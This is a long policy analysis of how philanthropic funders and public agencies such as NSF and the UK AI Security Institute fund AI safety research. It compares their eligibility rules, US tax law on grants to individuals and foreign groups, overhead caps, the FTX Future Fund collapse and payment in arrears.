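A career-transition grant pays for a person's time while they learn a new field, without requiring a particular piece of research in return. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* covers graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study, professional certificates and time spent exploring jobs. Applicants can be in any country and at any stage of their career. Coefficient's examples include an undergraduate who wants a master's degree in machine learning, a software engineer who needs three months to earn certificates in information security, and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical to explore AI safety.

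An applicant sends a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and any university transcripts. Coefficient aims to answer within six weeks. It may turn down a strong applicant who has equivalent support elsewhere. Grantees must report any other income they receive during the grant, and Coefficient may then change the grant's amount or length. In May 2026 it began several weeks of assessing applications jointly with BlueDot, but it kept the final decision.

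Coefficient, a private foundation, describes four past recipients of its grants. One, Alexandra Souly, was a software engineer at Microsoft when a grant paid for her master's degree at University College London. She later co-wrote StrongREJECT, a widely used test of attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and became a scientist at UK AISI, a government institute, where she looks for signs of misalignment in the most advanced models. Another, Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, used one grant to spend a year moving into AI governance and a second to support a PhD at Cambridge.

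Coefficient chose these stories, so they can't show how often the grants succeed. Bryce Cai, who co-founded a biology software company and now tests AI models at the nonprofit SecureBio, estimated that without his grant he would have moved into AI safety several months later. If he is typical, the grants mostly speed up moves that would have happened anyway. That is still worth something to a funder who thinks the next few years matter most, but less than an extra researcher would be.

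Few public research programmes offer an equivalent, and one reason is accounting. NSF reimburses project costs, and someone who spends six months reading textbooks has no project to charge them to. Governments do pay for training, but mostly through degrees and postdoctoral posts, where a university can vouch for the person. NSF's graduate fellowships, for example, support students at American universities, and the university handles the money.

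Politics is probably another reason. Coefficient is particularly interested in people who have thought deeply about global catastrophic risks, and it asks applicants how their careers could reduce those risks. A foundation can choose people who share its concerns, but if a public agency did so, critics would complain that it was paying people for their opinions. Legislators could also reasonably ask why taxpayers should fund an engineer's career break if she may then take a highly paid job at an AI company.

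### How the written terms compare

Philanthropic funders differ from each other almost as much as they differ from NSF. The table covers the Long-Term Future Fund, its successor and five other funders, including Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors fund projects together, and the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropies in 2023. The row for the AI Safety Fund gives the terms in its launch announcement, while the other rows give terms from 2025 or 2026. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives money for a project that has no charitable status of its own.

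| Funder | Individuals | New groups | Companies | Applicants abroad | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (closing) | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | About six weeks after the deadline |
| Transformative AI Fund | Yes | Yes, its main purpose | Within its scope | No limit announced | No promise yet |
| Lightcone Commons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two months in the first round, then a round every three months |
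| Foresight Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can explain why they need a grant | Yes, but it prefers people who will work at its hubs | About three months after the deadline |
| SFF | Only with a fiscal sponsor | Charities, projects with a charitable host, and registered companies | Normally only in the US, UK, Canada and Australia | Nonprofits in most countries, except US foreign adversaries | Six to eight months |
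| Schmidt Sciences | Only at a university or research institution | Only with charitable status or an equivalent | As partners of a university or nonprofit | Yes | One 2026 call, closed in May |
| AI Safety Fund | Only with an affiliation | Start-ups | Start-ups | Yes | Varies by call |

The most important difference between the funders is whether a person without an institution can receive money. The first four funders in the table will consider such a person, while the other three want an organisation of some kind. A funder's wording can hide this requirement. The AI Safety Fund said at its launch that it would support "independent researchers", by which it meant people at universities, research institutes and start-ups who were independent of the AI companies that paid for the fund.

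The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a reputation for funding unusual ideas, but it cannot recommend a grant to an individual who does not already have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor. It only recommends grants, which other bodies pay. It attributes some of its conditions on foreign companies to US charity law. It is more flexible with large institutions, since a university can submit a separate application for each of its laboratories.

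An application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) normally reaches the evaluators only if it has first received a "speculation grant", a faster award that trusted people approve on a rolling basis. Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses those people. SFF reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one, so an application without a speculation grant rarely gets a full evaluation. The 95% figure is not the share of applicants who succeed.

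The table also weakens the claim that private money is fast. SFF's main round takes six to eight months, though most people who ask for a speculation grant hear back within about a month. EA Funds argues for speed more forcefully than anyone, but it has declined to publish a target response time until it is sure it can meet one. It also warns that responses will be slower at first, so applicants with rent to pay cannot plan around its response times.

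Terms can also become less generous without any change in who may apply. In an earlier programme for AI security, the Foresight Institute took applications all year, awarded $10,000 to over $300,000, and aimed to decide within eight weeks of each quarterly deadline. Its latest call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, had one deadline, at the end of October 2026. Typical grants were $30,000 to $100,000, and the review takes about three months. Individuals could apply to both.

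Lightcone Commons has the most permissive terms. Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes the platform he founded as coordinating money for individuals, companies, foreign applicants and US organisations that lobby. Evaluators can also recommend people who never applied. Donors can still limit what their own money supports, so an applicant may be eligible for the platform but not for money from the donor who would have liked the project most.

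### Supervision and conflicts of interest

Defenders of the public rules would object that a lone researcher could take the money and do nothing without anyone noticing. At some funders, this might be possible. The Survival and Flourishing Fund generally does not track what grantees do after a grant, and leaves any reporting to the organization that pays the grant. Lightcone Commons asks evaluators to do basic fraud checks.

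A funder can check grantees more closely without requiring them to have an employer, as Foresight Institute does. Successful applicants must disclose any bankruptcy or criminal proceedings, provide tax documents and an itemised budget, and send regular progress updates. For larger projects, Foresight may pay in instalments that depend on meeting milestones. These checks cost far less than an NSF review of accounting systems, and they seem about right for a grant of $50,000.

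Supporters of open funding accept that judging people is hard. Habryka writes that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial. He thinks the vast majority of philanthropists fail to give away many millions without being fooled by grifters or slipping into bureaucratic conformity. He proposes recruiting evaluators with good track records and letting donors watch them argue.

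But the bigger problem with working alone is probably honest failure. A researcher can spend a year on an idea that a colleague would have told her was wrong, and send optimistic progress reports the whole time. University researchers already have colleagues, but philanthropic funders have to arrange them for people working alone, and some do. This is why Foresight's strong preference for people who will work at its hubs makes sense, even though it disadvantages applicants elsewhere.

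The best evidence for the defenders comes from *Closing the LTFF*, in which the outgoing manager writes that many of the grants he was most excited about were legally complex, including grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy advocacy. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time and created disproportionate risk for CEA, so he adjusted which grants he would consider to suit CEA's operations. He calls this a reasonable choice for CEA, but not one he wants to keep making. EA Funds and CEA are now working on smoother procedures. If a charity that set out to fund individuals finds grants to them this difficult, it is easier to understand why a government agency avoids them.

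Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. The Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time managers who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded. They could judge a proposal better than a full-time official, but in a small field they were likely to know the applicants and might have worked with them or hoped to hire them.

The closing of the fund is an example. Its managers decided to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money under their own oversight, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Habryka, who runs Lightcone Commons, was one of those managers. To avoid the appearance of a conflict, Lightcone waived its 5% fees on the contribution, worth about $100,000 on the roughly $2 million the fund planned to put into the round.

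The waiver removes the financial benefit, but the same few people still decide where the money goes. The managers reply that donors had trusted their judgement in particular, and that handing the decision to strangers would have honoured the donations less well. This is a fair reply for people who chose to give to that fund, but it would not work for taxpayers, who never chose the people making the decisions. NSF's ban on Open Philanthropy staff taking part in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems proposals reflects this difference.

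Lightcone Commons also pays evaluators 2% of the money that donors direct through them, so they gain from being persuasive as well as from being right. Habryka relies partly on openness, since donors can read most evaluations and evaluators can challenge each other. Zvi Mowshowitz, an SFF evaluator, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that SFF is unusually good at getting people not to game the system and at shutting out those who try, and that Lightcone Commons will have to do the same. He also worries that taking part could distort evaluators' thinking, though he says this hasn't happened to him at SFF. Norms against gaming the system can work in a small group where people know each other, but they may not last if the money grows as much as EA Funds expects.

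### Dependence on one donor, and the FTX Future Fund

A grantee with a single wealthy donor can lose all its funding when that donor changes their mind or runs out of money. The clearest case is the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched in February 2022. As this side of the argument recommends, the fund accepted applications from individuals and new organisations, decided quickly, and gave outside experts budgets to award on its behalf. That June, it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, with AI safety among its main causes.

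In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Some grantees had already left jobs or hired people because they expected money that never arrived.

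Those who had already received their money risked having to repay it. US bankruptcy law lets the managers of a bankrupt company's estate reclaim some payments the company made in the two years before it failed, to repay its creditors. Good faith mainly protects recipients who gave something of similar value in return, such as a supplier who delivered goods. A charity usually gives nothing in return for a grant, so it could be blameless and still have to repay. In December 2022, FTX's estate invited recipients of FTX money to return it voluntarily, and warned that giving the same amount to another charity would not protect them from a claim.

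The larger recipients responded in different ways. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, said it would return its $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity group that then housed both CEA and EA Funds, agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In 2023, the estate's lawyers went to court for information about $6.5 million that went to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco.

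None of NSF's eligibility rules would have prevented this, because they test whether the recipient is sound, and here the unsound party was the donor. Grantees rarely have the time or access to investigate a donor, and professional investors with far more of both also trusted FTX. But an institution helps afterwards. A university that has to repay a grant can use other income, negotiate through its lawyers and keep paying the researcher. Someone who has already spent a personal grant on rent can't do any of this. The FTX case is therefore a better argument for having a host organisation than anything in the record of misspent grants.

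Supporters of open funding can answer that the field needs more donors, and that requiring people to join a university would have kept many of the same people from getting any money at all. Finding more donors has not been easy. Soon after FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost FTX funding. This was generous and probably saved some good projects, but it also left the field more dependent on its largest remaining donor. Even funds that looked separate drew on Open Philanthropy's money. By December 2023, according to a note under *EA Funds organisational update*, the Long-Term Future Fund had raised enough from other donors to claim all $3.5 million that Open Philanthropy had offered in matching money.

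The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to reduce this dependence through matching pledges, in which a donor promises to add, say, two dollars for every dollar a grantee raises elsewhere. It hopes this will bring in new donors and make its grantees more independent. This may work, but a grantee whose outside donors give mainly because of the match will still be in trouble if Tallinn stops offering it.

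A solvent donor can also cause problems by changing its plans. Coefficient Giving announced that it planned to give $8 million to $10 million through its call for proposals on forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in early February 2026. On 25 February, it said it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but it expected to fund fewer of them than it had announced. Public agencies would have at least as much freedom to change their plans under OMB's proposed rule.

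## The case that philanthropic money is less open than it looks

Sceptics accept most of the argument for paying whoever can do the work, but doubt that philanthropies follow it. A funder may invite anyone to apply and still be unable to pay some applicants, because tax law restricts the legal body that holds its money. A funder can narrow the field further by relying on its own contacts, though it can change that practice, unlike the tax code.

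### The body that writes the cheque

Coefficient Giving is a group of organisations that advises donors and moves their money, though people often call it a foundation. According to its *Our Structure*, the grants its staff recommend come from a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, donor-advised funds, the Good Ventures Foundation, and an "action fund" with a looser tax status that allows more political work. In 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it listed Good Ventures first among the most common sources. The staff who investigate grants typically work for a limited liability company (LLC), which makes no grants.

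US law treats these bodies very differently:

| Vehicle | Can it pay a person? | Can it pay a foreign nonprofit? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes, after the tax authority approves its selection procedure | Yes, with extra legal checks | Good Ventures Foundation |
| Donor-advised fund | No, in practice | Yes, usually with extra legal checks | Source of some Coefficient grants |
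| Public charity | Yes, if the payment serves its charitable purpose | Yes, on the same condition | Home of the Long-Term Future Fund |
| LLC | Yes, but its owners get no tax deduction | Yes, but its owners get no tax deduction | Employer of Coefficient's grant staff |

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code lists the payments it must avoid. According to Counsel Stack's *Taxes on taxable expenditures*, a foundation that makes such a payment owes 20% of the amount in tax, and a manager who knowingly agreed to it owes 5%. Congress doubled both rates in 2006. The foundation must then correct the mistake, normally by trying to recover the money, or face a much larger second tax.

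Grants to individuals for travel, study or similar purposes are on the list unless they pass several tests, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, explains in *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*. The foundation must choose people on an objective and nondiscriminatory basis, under a procedure the IRS has approved in advance. Nobody on the selection committee may be in a position to benefit from the choice. The money must pay for a degree scholarship, a prize, or something with a specific aim, such as producing a report or improving the grantee's scientific skills. The foundation must also plan to collect reports on what the grantee did.

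A stipend for an independent researcher to study deception in AI models should fit the last category easily, so a private foundation can legally pay her if it first gets IRS approval for its grant procedure. The foundation files one form, and the approval covers later grants unless the programme changes materially, according to older IRS training material. If the IRS has not replied within 45 days, the foundation may treat the procedure as approved. But a grant that it makes before approval is taxable even if it meets every other test. This requirement is a much greater burden for a foundation that wants to support one person this month than for one that plans hundreds of such grants.

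The law is also stricter about how a foundation chooses people than about how it chooses organisations. A foundation can give $50 million to an established US charity without an objective selection procedure, because section 4945 does not require one for such grants. The regulations let a foundation pick a single person who is exceptionally qualified for the work, but only with the IRS's approval. A funder that prefers to choose through private conversations will therefore find organisations easier to fund than people.

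A foundation can avoid the individual tests by regranting, which means giving the money to an intermediary that chooses the final recipients. The IRS accepts this if the foundation doesn't earmark the money for a named person, has no agreement that lets it influence the choice, and leaves the selection completely to the intermediary. The Long-Term Future Fund received Good Ventures money this way. Grantable's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa Inc*, which draws on tax filings, lists a $4,842,545 payment in 2024 for that fund and its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund.

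The chairs of both funds had also joined Open Philanthropy's staff, and in 2023 the *EA Funds organisational update* announced that they would step down as part of an effort to separate the organisations. An applicant whom Open Philanthropy had turned down might therefore have met some of the same people when applying to the supposedly independent funds, though the overlap is not evidence that Open Philanthropy chose the funds' grantees.

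A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gets a tax deduction when paying money in, and later advises the charity where to send it. Section 4966, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023), puts a 20% tax on any payment from such an account to an individual. Private foundations can use an approval procedure to avoid tax on grants to individuals, but donor-advised funds have no such option. The charity can instead set up a different kind of fund, in which the donor may sit on the selection committee but not control it and the charity's board approves the procedure, but few donors will go to that trouble for one stipend.

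This restriction could matter more as AI wealth grows. Someone whose shares in an AI company have risen sharply in value has a good tax reason to put them into a donor-advised fund now and choose recipients later. If much of the new money goes into these funds, independent researchers will be able to receive it only through an intermediary charity.

Public charities, which normally draw on a wide range of donors, have much more freedom. They don't need advance approval to pay a person, but they must keep records and be able to show that the payment served their charitable purpose. The Long-Term Future Fund could pay individuals and companies because it operated inside public charities, first Effective Ventures and then CEA.

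EA Funds' move between the two charities shows how much the host charity can affect applicants. EA Funds planned to join CEA on 1 July 2025. Under the plan in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, CEA would review each recommended grant for legal compliance. *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July* announced a two-month pause in processing new grants during the move. Afterwards, EA Funds gave priority to US and UK charities applying to the Long-Term Future Fund, citing operational reasons, and told individuals to allow extra time. The fund managers' views on independent researchers had presumably not changed. But EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund could still take applications from every kind of applicant, so the change of charity can't be the whole explanation.

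An LLC is an ordinary company, so it can pay anyone, buy shares or support a political candidate. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, wrote that Open Philanthropy chose this form because a private foundation would have limited the time staff could spend on opportunities outside the charitable sector, such as an earlier investment in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat. The choice meant giving up a tax deduction for running costs. He still expected the vast majority of recommended grants to be eligible for charitable money, and expected the LLC to employ staff without making grants directly. The LLC therefore gives staff freedom over what they investigate, but most of the money is still subject to the stricter rules for charitable funds.

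British charities face a simpler rule. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, lets a charity fund a company or other non-charity, but only for work that furthers the charity's own purposes for the public benefit. The charity must restrict the grant to that work, monitor the spending, and keep any private benefit incidental. It could pay a start-up to build and publish a free test for deceptive models, but it could not give the start-up unrestricted funding. If the money goes abroad, the trustees must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient uses it for charitable purposes, or the charity may lose some of its tax relief.

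### Paying people in other countries

A US private foundation has three ways to pay a foreign nonprofit without owing the section 4945 tax, according to the IRS. The simplest is to fund one that the IRS recognises as a public charity, though few small foreign groups have applied for that status. The foundation can also obtain an equivalency determination, which is written advice from a lawyer, accountant or other qualified tax adviser that the group would count as a public charity if it were American. It can generally rely on the advice for two tax years. Otherwise, it must exercise "expenditure responsibility", which means making sure the group spends the money only on the agreed purpose, collecting full reports from it, and reporting the details to the IRS.

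According to the Council on Foundations' *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility*, an equivalency determination needs affidavits, documents translated into English, and detailed accounts from previous years. It spares the grantee the regular reports and separate account for the money that expenditure responsibility requires. A group in Nairobi that started last year has no previous accounts, so its funder would probably have to use expenditure responsibility. A public university in Toronto is easier to fund, because US regulations generally treat an agency of a foreign government like a public charity. No foundation excludes new foreign groups by name, but these checks favour older and larger organisations.

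The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that if it can recommend money for a company outside its four usual countries, it will probably need the company to accept a stricter commitment to open-source development or some other legal restriction. An open-source commitment suits a company that wants to publish a safety tool, but not one that plans to sell it.

Funders also face limits that they can't remove with better paperwork. Coefficient Giving told applicants to its forecasting call that they could in principle apply from anywhere, but that legal and logistical problems might make it impossible to fund people in some places. It didn't name the places. The most likely obstacles are sanctions and the recipient country's laws on foreign money.

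US sanctions bar Americans from most dealings with Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and with listed people and organisations anywhere, unless the Treasury gives permission or a standing exemption applies. A doctoral student in Tehran might qualify for an exemption, but her funder would need a sanctions lawyer to be sure, and could face a penalty even for an honest mistake. The legal advice might cost as much as a small stipend. An Iranian researcher who lives in London is usually much easier to pay, because most of these rules depend on residence rather than citizenship.

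Some funders exclude more applicants than sanctions require. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, excludes US foreign adversaries, including China, even though most Chinese universities are not under financial sanctions.

China also limits who can receive foreign philanthropic money. Since 2017, a foreign nonprofit working in mainland China has had to either register an office with the police, with the backing of an approved Chinese body, or have a Chinese partner institution file the paperwork for a temporary activity. Chinese organisations and individuals may not accept money from a foreign nonprofit that has done neither, so an independent AI safety researcher in Beijing can't lawfully take a stipend from such an American foundation. A professor at a Chinese university has a better chance, since the university can act as the partner. Academic exchanges with foreign universities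 come under separate rules, so she may find it simpler to work with a foreign university than with a foundation.

In India, an organisation needs government registration under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act before it can accept foreign donations. To register, it must normally have existed for three years and spent a minimum amount on its work. A newer group can ask for permission to accept a specific sum from a specific donor, but approval can be slow. Since 2020, recipients have not been able to pass foreign money on to other organisations, and they can spend at most 20% of it on administration.

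India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act rules out a common philanthropic method for funding AI safety work there. An American funder can give money to a trusted group in Berkeley and let it choose dozens of small recipients, but it can't have a group in Bengaluru share the money among other Indian organisations. Scholarships and stipends for individuals may be simpler, because the act exempts them from some of its prohibitions. Anyone who wants to start an Indian AI safety nonprofit with foreign money may first have to run it for three years on other funding.

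### The cost of working through a university

Philanthropies can also discourage applicants who have excellent legal status by paying too little of their indirect costs. Universities charge funders for these costs as a percentage of a project's direct costs, and each large American research university negotiates its rate with the federal government. Rates above 50% are common, but many foundations pay much less.

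A project with $200,000 in direct costs, mostly salaries and computing, would have $110,000 in indirect costs at a university rate of 55%. A funder that limits indirect costs to 10% of direct costs would pay $20,000 of that, leaving $90,000 uncovered. The actual gap may be smaller, because universities normally don't apply the rate to equipment, tuition and some other items. If those came to $60,000, the university would charge 55% on the remaining $140,000, or $77,000, and the gap would shrink to $57,000.

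The university doesn't have to cover the whole gap in cash, since the building would exist without the project. But somebody has to process the hiring, run the computers and handle the accounts, and a department that takes many such grants must pay for this from other income. Some universities will accept a low rate if the funder has a written policy that applies to everyone. Others may refuse, or tell the professor to make up the difference from her own funds. A professor with a large federal grant can often do this, but a new professor usually can't.

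Coefficient Giving's terms can also be worse for universities than for other applicants. In its forecasting call, it applied the 10% limit to universities and community colleges but reviewed other applicants' overheads case by case. A research nonprofit could therefore recover more overhead than a university for the same work, if Coefficient thought its costs were reasonable. The 2025 technical call had a 10% limit but did not make this distinction.

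The gift-office route that Open Philanthropy offered in 2025 can avoid the problem, because a university usually applies its full rate only to sponsored research, where the funder expects reports or results. The professor gets her $200,000 without anyone breaking a policy, but the university still bears the cost of hosting the project. The funder also gives up some control, which may be worthwhile for a small grant to a researcher it trusts.

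The US government tried to adopt rates close to the foundations'. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced a flat 15% rate, citing the low rates that foundations pay as one reason. The energy department, NSF and the defence department announced their own 15% caps within months. Universities and their allies sued, and federal judges blocked all four. An appeals court upheld the ruling against NIH in January 2026, which left the negotiated rates in place. The executive order behind OMB's rewrite of the Uniform Guidance also told OMB to limit what grants pay for facilities and administration, so a cap could still return through that rewrite.

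A federal cap would make the foundations' limits harder for universities to accept. At 15%, the example project would bring in $30,000 toward overhead and leave $80,000 uncovered, nearly as much as under the 10% limit. Universities can absorb the gap on a few philanthropic grants partly because federal grants pay closer to the full cost of the same buildings and offices. If both kinds of funder paid 10% or 15%, universities might become much choosier about the outside money their professors could take for AI safety work.

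### Selection behind an open call

Most of the sceptics' case concerns applicants whom a funder can legally pay. The OpenAI Foundation and Astralis, which have no open application route, account for roughly $350 million of the money expected in 2026, if Astralis spends all it has raised. Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and the Survival and Flourishing Fund do take applications, but together they account for about $120 million. Even the Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on trusted people to pick out applications through its speculation grants.

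A personal introduction can matter elsewhere too. In *Closing the LTFF*, the outgoing manager writes that he wanted to preserve his fund's role as a well-known place where individuals with promising early projects could apply at any time "without needing an introduction". He probably would not have singled this out if it were normal in the field.

The people who make decisions also move between funders. Lowe Lundin led AI grantmaking at Astralis before he took charge of the Transformative AI Fund, and the former head of the Long-Term Future Fund now advises him, according to EA Funds. That former head also planned to take part in the first round of Lightcone Commons, which has imported almost all of his old fund's applications where it had permission. The import lets applicants reach several donors with one form, but someone who made a poor impression in 2025 may find the same person judging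 the same proposal in 2026.

A funder can exclude people without a formal rule by setting a higher bar for them. Coefficient Giving set one for individuals and companies in its forecasting call, and it intended to favour applicants with a history of working on global catastrophic risks. Neither condition was absolute, and Coefficient thought that some of the best projects might come from people who disagreed with it about those risks. But it didn't plan to give feedback to most rejected applicants, which saves staff time but leaves outsiders guessing about things that insiders could learn informally.

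The choice of topics can have a similar effect. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 research areas in 2025 leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew and were not meant to be the most important ones. It also set a high bar for conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and for entirely new approaches to aligning systems much smarter than people. These are some of the easiest topics to work on without a laboratory or a large computing budget. The bar was the same for professors, but it probably affected independent researchers most.

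### The funders' replies

Funders can defend much of this. In a small field, knowing someone's work is useful evidence, and a grantmaker who ignored it would make worse choices. Invitations also save the time of people who would otherwise apply and be rejected, as happened with 548 applications to grantmaking.ai. An open call may not make sense for very large grants, since few people could credibly run an organisation with a nine-figure budget and a funder can probably find most of them by asking around.

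Funders may also set a higher bar for individuals more because of the legal work involved than because of snobbery. The Long-Term Future Fund's difficulties suggest that a grant to a person can take as much legal work as a much larger grant to a charity, so a funder with limited staff will reasonably want more from a grant to an individual. Part of the apparent preference for insiders therefore comes from tax and compliance rules, and would remain even if funders' attitudes changed.

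A third reply, which is true, is that the field has become more open. *Closing the LTFF* notes that there were few other funders of AI safety in 2017, while several now run high-volume programmes for technical research, career changes and policy. Coefficient's capacity-building programme is a good example. But EA Funds itself gives the best argument against relying on networks. It warns donors who give alone that, without a good flow of applications, they tend to fund whatever is easiest to find, which is usually what needs the money least. Professional grantmakers who rely on acquaintances have the same problem, even if they know more people.

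Nobody appears to publish the share of AI safety money that goes through open calls, so the evidence is rough. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million through its 2025 technical call, or about 11% of its commitments to the field that year. The share it awarded through open applications was probably higher, because the call's final total may have exceeded $40 million and other programmes also took applications. But even if that share were a third, most of the money would still have gone out by other routes.

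Philanthropic money looks more open when counted by grants instead of dollars. All of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants over nine years add up to less than a quarter of Coefficient's single grant to Resolution. But for someone who needs $40,000 to work for a year, the number of small grants matters far more than the total dollars, and philanthropy is much more open at that scale. The sceptics have a stronger case about who gets to build large organisations and set the field's direction.

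The money for small grants is also modest. The Transformative AI Fund, which is supposed to stay open to people without introductions, started with about $1 million and hopes to raise much more. The initial $1 million would pay for about 23 grants at the Long-Term Future Fund's average of $43,000.

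## The case for opening public programmes to more applicants

Governments could fund many of the people philanthropies can't afford to support, but government rules exclude most of them. Reformers would drop requirements such as a domestic address, a university post or a citizen in charge, because they doubt that these do much to show an agency whom it is paying or what happened to the money. They accept that an agency has to know both, so they would keep checks on identity, finances and results.

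The people who argue for this most openly tend to run or fund the Alignment Project, UK AISI's pooled grant fund. At its launch in July 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, UK AISI's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving described alignment as urgent and under-resourced, and called international coordination necessary. Peter Kyle, then the British science secretary, also wanted a coordinated global approach. OpenAI, which joined later, argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that nobody yet knows which approaches will last, so the field needs independent teams testing different assumptions. This argument bears more directly on eligibility, because if it is right, every rule that narrows who may propose an idea has a drawback, even when the people it excludes look less promising on average.

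### What the Alignment Project asks of applicants

The Alignment Project's first round took applications from July to September 2025, for grants that normally ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK AI Security Institute explained the conditions in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and in its answers to applicants' questions, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Applicants could have any nationality and work in any country. A university could submit any number of distinct proposals.

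UK AISI gave money only to organisations with a legal registration number, and accepted academic institutions, nonprofits and companies. It defined an academic institution as one that can receive money from its own country's research funding agency, such as NSF in the United States. This helps British officials, who can rely on the judgement of Brazil's funding agency instead of working out for themselves whether an unfamiliar Brazilian university is a serious one. UK AISI treated nonprofits similarly, accepting any legal entity that its own country registers as serving a public benefit. The weakness is that a research group would find it hard to qualify under either definition if its own government refused to fund or register it, perhaps for political reasons.

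The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole length of the grant. This ruled out most doctoral students in Britain and the United States, who usually don't count as employees. They could still join a project as collaborators, and if one led a shortlisted proposal, UK AISI would ask the team to put an employee in charge. The rule ensures that somebody has authority over the person spending the money, but some of the distinctions it makes are arbitrary. Dutch and Norwegian universities employ most of their doctoral candidates, so a student in Amsterdam might be able to lead a project that an equally good student in Oxford could not.

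The employment rule also affects professors. The funding agreement is between the funder and the university, and UK AISI planned to end it if the lead researcher moved to another university. A researcher who expects a better job offer during a project would have to weigh it against the grant.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was more welcoming on its website than in its definitions. *How to apply* invited researchers from "any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team worldwide". An independent researcher could apply but couldn't receive the money herself, so UK AISI would usually try to pair her with an organisation that could. She also had to persuade the reviewers that she could do the work. UK AISI warned career changers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work in the field, although its application pack welcomed people who were just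 beginning to explore it.

All applicants had to pass due diligence. UK AISI checked their legal registration and financial viability, and ran them through Spotlight, a government tool for screening grant applicants. Overseas researchers also faced anti-money-laundering checks. An application stopped if the checks pointed to fraud or financial instability, however good the research. UK AISI didn't publish a minimum level of reserves, so a new nonprofit could not know in advance whether it had enough.

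### Companies and the subsidy ceiling

British law limits the subsidies that public bodies can give to an "enterprise", meaning an organisation that offers goods or services on a market, whatever its legal form. A university doing basic research is not normally an enterprise, but a research institute that sells AI models may be. UK AISI said that an enterprise might be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 over three financial years under an exemption for small subsidies.

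The new grant counts towards the same ceiling. A start-up that has already received £250,000 under the exemption can therefore receive only another £65,000, and no company can receive a £1 million grant under the exemption. A public body can give a larger subsidy, but must first assess it against a set of legal principles, which takes time and advice.

The project therefore mostly offered companies investment. Private funders in the coalition could buy a stake in a company on ordinary venture capital terms, while universities and nonprofits received grants without giving up equity. This weakens the objection that a company's owners may profit from taxpayers' money, because the investors take the risk and share the profit.

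Venture funding only helps companies that investors want to own. Suppose two engineers in Manchester register a company because it is the quickest legal form to set up, and they plan to build a test for deceptive models and give it away. Because it is a company, it can't get an ordinary grant above the ceiling, and it isn't commercial enough for a venture fund. The engineers would probably do better to start again as a charity.

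### Payment in arrears

UK AISI pays its grants monthly in arrears, so recipients spend the money first and then claim it back. Each payment also depends on a report showing that the project has met its milestones. In exceptional cases, it may make one payment in advance.

A new nonprofit might find being paid in arrears harder than any of the eligibility rules. Suppose it wins £240,000 for a 12-month project starting in January and spends £20,000 a month, mostly on salaries. It sends in a claim at the end of each month, and UK AISI pays a month later.

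| Date | Spent so far | Received so far | Covered by the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January | £20,000 | £0 | £20,000 |
| End of February, just before the first payment | £40,000 | £0 | £40,000 |
| End of February, just after it | £40,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| End of March, just before the second payment | £60,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| End of December, just before that month's payment | £240,000 | £200,000 | £40,000 |

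The nonprofit has to cover about £40,000 of costs before it receives any money, and the shortfall returns to £40,000 every month until the project ends. If UK AISI queries a report and pays a month late, the shortfall grows to £60,000.

Shorter projects make the problem worse. UK AISI recommended that the projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. If the nonprofit spent the same £240,000 in six months, it would need about £80,000 of its own money, and for a £1 million project lasting six months it would need about £333,000.

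A large university would hardly notice any of these sums. The interest on a loan would be manageable for the nonprofit too. It would owe about £30,000 on average, which at 12% a year would cost about £3,600, or 1.5% of the grant. Finding a lender would be harder, since the nonprofit has no property and a bank may not accept a promise of reimbursement as security. The nonprofit might also have to pay the interest from other income, because UK AISI does not list interest as an eligible cost.

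UK AISI could pay new nonprofits an advance at little risk. If it paid £40,000 at the start and deducted it from the last two claims, the nonprofit would never have to cover costs while waiting for reimbursement. UK AISI can already pay advances, but only case by case, so applicants can't rely on getting one when deciding whether to apply. A standard advance for organisations below a certain size would probably help new nonprofits more than further encouragement on the website.

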